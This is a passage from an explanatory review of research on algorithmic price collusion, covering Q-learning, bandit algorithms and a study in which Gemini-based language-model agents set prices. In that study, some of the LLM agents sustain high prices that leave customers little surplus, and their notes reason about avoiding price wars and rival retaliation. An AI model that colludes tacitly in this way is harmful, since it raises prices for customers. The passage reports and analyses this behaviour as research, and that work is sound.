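Much of the concern about algorithmic collusion comes from an earlier experiment with a different method, Q-learning. In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello found that Q-learning algorithms competing under logit demand reached prices above the Nash equilibrium. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a score for each price in each situation. After every round, it moves the score of the price it posted towards the profit it earned plus a discounted value for the next situation. If the situation is defined as the pair of prices from the previous round, the algorithm can learn to respond to a rival's price cut.

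Bichler and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in the symmetric logit duopoly. With 21 prices there are 441 situations, so each firm has to learn 9,261 scores, whereas a bandit algorithm learns 21. They therefore ran the experiment for 3 million rounds. High prices again appeared mostly when an algorithm played against another of the same type, and they appeared late and abruptly, probably once the algorithms had almost stopped exploring. Training the algorithms beforehand made no substantial difference.

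Later research has weakened the case that Q-learning generally leads to collusion. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov (2024) found no high prices when the algorithms explored enough. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel (2022) examined how Q-learning works and saw no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* found that algorithms trained in one environment no longer sustain high prices when moved to another. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2024) showed that, under all-or-nothing demand, the outcome depends on details such as whether the algorithm updates its estimates for all prices or only for the one it posted.

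Lambin showed in 2024 that Q-learning can reach high prices without memory of past prices, which rules out punishment as the cause. Memoryless Q-learning closely resembles epsilon-greedy, which reached competitive prices in the main experiments. Bichler and colleagues suggest that the results differ because exploration fades over time in Q-learning but stayed constant in their epsilon-greedy algorithm.

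### More sellers and more products

Under the linear demand formula, the Nash and joint-profit prices stay at 0.40 and 0.80 however many sellers there are. Bichler and colleagues tested up to ten sellers in this market. When all of them used UCB, prices fell as the number of sellers grew, but with ten sellers they were still above equilibrium. According to the abstract of the journal version, high prices vanish as sellers are added, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

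Switching one seller from UCB to another algorithm lowered prices but did not always make them competitive. In the example with two prices, a duopolist that tries 0.80 while its rival charges 0.40 sells nothing. In a market of ten, trying 0.80 still beats the usual 0.144 if at least seven of the nine rivals try it in the same round, so a single seller who doesn't try it then matters much less. In simulations with ten sellers who used either UCB or Exp3, prices were above equilibrium only when most sellers used UCB.

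The simulations also covered a more realistic market based on American breakfast cereals, with 24 products sold by five firms. The demand model allowed different customers to substitute between products in different ways. A separate learner set the price of each product. It received either the profit from that product alone or the total profit of the firm that sold it.

When the learners received their firm's total profit, Exp3 first raised prices steeply and then lowered them steadily over 500,000 rounds. Prices fell much more slowly in a second city and quarter. Thompson sampling did less well, with about half of its runs in the first market ending at high prices and an average index of about 0.25 in the second. This may be because learning was slow, since each learner's feedback depended on 23 other prices that were all changing.

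Prices became competitive fairly quickly when each Thompson-sampling learner received only the profit from its own product. The index could even fall below zero because its reference equilibrium assumed that each firm coordinated the prices of its own products.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can also set prices, without a fixed rule for updating them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tested such models, mostly in a market with all-or-nothing demand. Each firm had a cost of 0.10, and customers bought 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36. The grid had 21 prices, starting at cost and rising in steps of 0.013. With two firms, the equilibrium prices are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, again cost and the next two prices on the grid. The study's price index is 0 at cost and 1 at the top price, so equilibrium prices have an index of at most 0.10.

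The study first ran seven standard algorithms against one another and against themselves for 10 million rounds. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices. These included Exp3 and a bandit version of Blum and Mansour's swap-regret method, each playing against itself. The exceptions were:

| Pairing | Price index |
|---|---|
| UCB against UCB | 0.93 |
| Proximal policy optimization against weighted fictitious play | 0.46 |
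| UCB against proximal policy optimization | 0.25 |

Weighted fictitious play posts the best reply to a record of the rival's past prices that gives recent rounds more weight.

The result for the swap-regret method matches the prediction of the theorem on correlated equilibria. The Exp3 result is new information, because with fixed demand, low external regret would allow two firms to keep about 74 per cent of monopoly profit, and the elimination argument does not apply when the price grid includes cost. Pairs of algorithms with full feedback needed at most 10,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, but pairs without it typically needed about 600,000 and sometimes several million.

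The study then tested language models in two main forms, both using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A single-price agent posted one price per round after seeing the recent history, including its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, a distribution agent assigned a probability to each price on the grid, based on a summary of its own results. It did not see its rival's prices.

Distribution agents that updated every 25 rounds earned 71 to 72 per cent of total profit against Exp3, UCB, proximal policy optimization and the swap-regret method. The agents profited by undercutting the bandit algorithms, which were still far from settled when the matches ended after 2,000 rounds. A single-price agent earned 63 per cent against Exp3 in one run of 300 rounds. It earned only 29 per cent against coin betting, an algorithm with full feedback.

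When language models competed with each other, two distribution agents soon reached competitive prices and left customers 95 per cent of the available surplus. Two single-price agents left customers only 15 per cent, which corresponds to an average transaction price of about 0.32.

To find the cause, the study changed one feature of the single-price agents at a time in the logit market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the price index. Each variant had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

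Different kinds of agent still reached high prices when competing with hidden prices. In one run, a single-price agent faced a distribution agent that updated every round, and both could see each other's prices. In the last 100 rounds, the single-price agent always charged 0.36. The distribution agent matched that price in two thirds of those rounds, undercut it by one step in the rest, and took 66 per cent of the profit. When the distribution agent could not see its rival's price, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The average price was lower, at 0.26, but the distribution agent took 71 per cent of the profit.

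Adding sellers did not always lower prices. Three single-price agents ended with an average transaction price of 0.26, while four ended with 0.36. Each market had only one run of 300 rounds, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of adding a seller.

These high prices are consistent with the theorems, because the agents do not meet the theorems' conditions. Two firms that both charge 0.36 earn 130 each per round, and either could have earned 247 by charging one step less. Each firm's external regret is therefore 117 per round, or 45 per cent of the monopoly profit. Over 300 rounds, exponential weights with full feedback would guarantee a regret of at most about 20 per cent.

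The agents' written notes suggest why they pass up this gain. Single-price agents often mention avoiding price wars, and in high-price markets they often reason that undercutting could lead the rival to charge less later. Regret does not account for this possibility because it is calculated with the rival's past prices held fixed. According to the study, however, such notes may not reflect how a model chose its price.

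The theorems do not explain why the distribution agents set competitive prices either. The study imitated these agents with a simple search rule that favours recently profitable prices, avoids prices above its usual level and keeps much of its previous distribution. The rule's final prices differed from the agents' by only 0.02 on average, but its regret would not vanish against some sequences of rival prices.
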